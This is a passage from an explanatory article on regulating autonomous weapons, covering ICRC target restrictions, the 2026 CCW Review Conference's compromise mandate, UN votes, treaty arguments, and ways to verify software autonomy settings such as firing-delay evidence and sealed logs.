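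A missile is always a military object, so this restriction suits missile defence well. It suits newer targets less well. A purpose-built attack boat is military by nature, but a speedboat that fighters have borrowed and filled with explosives is probably military only because of its use, as is a hijacked airliner. Under the ICRC's rule, a crew could still fire at either, but a person would have to select the target. Most boats are slow enough to leave time for this. An airliner flying at 250 metres per second covers 10 kilometres in 40 seconds, which gives an officer more time than a fast missile does but very little for such a serious decision.

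The restriction also does not solve misidentification, because it protects people only as well as the sensors can recognise the permitted targets. Patriot's rule in 2003 covered anti-radiation missiles, which are military by nature, but the Tornado met the computer's criteria for one.

### The November conference

The CCW's parties held their Seventh Review Conference from 16 to 20 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a binding treaty. New Zealand's frigates carry Phalanx, so a country can support such a treaty without wanting to ban automatic ship defences.

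Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach. The CCW takes decisions by consensus, so one determined opponent could have blocked it. According to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), which cites AP, the parties instead agreed to work towards a possible accord by 2028.

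The compromise was partly about the mandate's wording. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations refused to let it use the word "negotiate", and the parties settled on "develop" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a mandate to begin drafting an instrument (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

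Over the next two years, an expert group will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one immediately.

Supporters have done better in the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, although the resolutions they have backed there are not binding. In October 2026, 163 states in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to an ICRC statement that Anews quotes. A year earlier, 156 had supported a more cautious text in the same committee. That text called for the experts to finish their work "with a view to future negotiation", according to the campaign group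 Stop Killer Robots (2025). The full Assembly then adopted the 2025 text by 164 votes to six, with seven abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's record of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for landmines and cluster bombs. The United States and Russia never joined those treaties. A similar agreement on autonomous weapons could bind countries that buy Phalanx or Patriot, but probably not the United States, which makes both.

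### Reasons for and against a treaty

Austria told a preparatory meeting in September that different national interpretations could undermine the law, and that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the remaining disputes, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript. Campaigners say armies are already using these weapons. Human Rights Watch warns in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that the weapons will become an established part of military practice before any rules exist.

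Russia told the same meeting that existing law fully applies and that it sees no convincing case for further restrictions. It claimed that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, and it wants each state to choose its own methods of human control. The United States also argues that existing law is enough. Türkiye accepted the experts' report on the understanding that it creates no new duties and does not rule out automatic self-protection within limits that a person has authorised.

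The objection that a treaty would leave ships helpless against missiles is weak. The ICRC says the draft measures reflect what armed forces already do with existing autonomous weapons, and a careful Aegis crew chooses its targets, sector and settings beforehand. A binding rule would change little for such a crew. It would have more effect on a navy that left its guns on automatic in busy waters, where civilians would also benefit most.

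Opponents have a better argument against fixed numerical limits. If a treaty allowed only 12 automatic engagements, an attacker could send 13 missiles. A limit chosen for an air base might be useless for a ship. The draft avoids this by letting each country set its own figures, but a government could then choose limits so loose that they change nothing. Requiring each government to record its figures and justify them in its legal review would be a reasonable compromise.

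### Checking a software setting

Inspectors can count missiles and measure launchers, but autonomy may be only a setting in a weapon's software. Phalanx looks the same in manual and automatic mode, so a crew could switch to manual before inspectors arrived and back after they left. A software update could also let a remotely controlled drone choose its own targets.

The group's description of autonomous weapons partly avoids this problem because it depends on what a weapon can do, so inspectors would not need to know which mode a crew had used. They would still need to find out what the software can do, and Türkiye has stated for the record that nothing in the report should require countries to share source code or training data. Most of the proposed limits are also settings, so identifying a weapon as autonomous would not show whether its crew had respected them.

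The December draft has no provision for outside inspection and relies on each country to investigate its own incidents, which would not have satisfied Canada after Iran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752. The CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers has no inspections either, yet no army is known to have used such lasers widely. But a blinded soldier is evidence of a possible violation, whereas an airliner's wreckage doesn't show whether a person or a program fired the missile.

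The time between detection and firing gives some evidence of whether a person judged the shot. If a battery fires half a second after its radar first detects an aircraft, nobody judged that shot. A delay of 15 seconds is much weaker evidence that somebody did, because the computer may have spent the time tracking the target or waiting for it to come into range.

Sealed records could provide more. A navy could give a neutral body a digital fingerprint of its firing rules and logs, like the one in the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, without revealing the contents. After an accident, the navy would open the records to investigators, who could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had changed them. The government would have to agree to this beforehand. The recorders would also have to work, unlike those of the Patriot battalion that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003.
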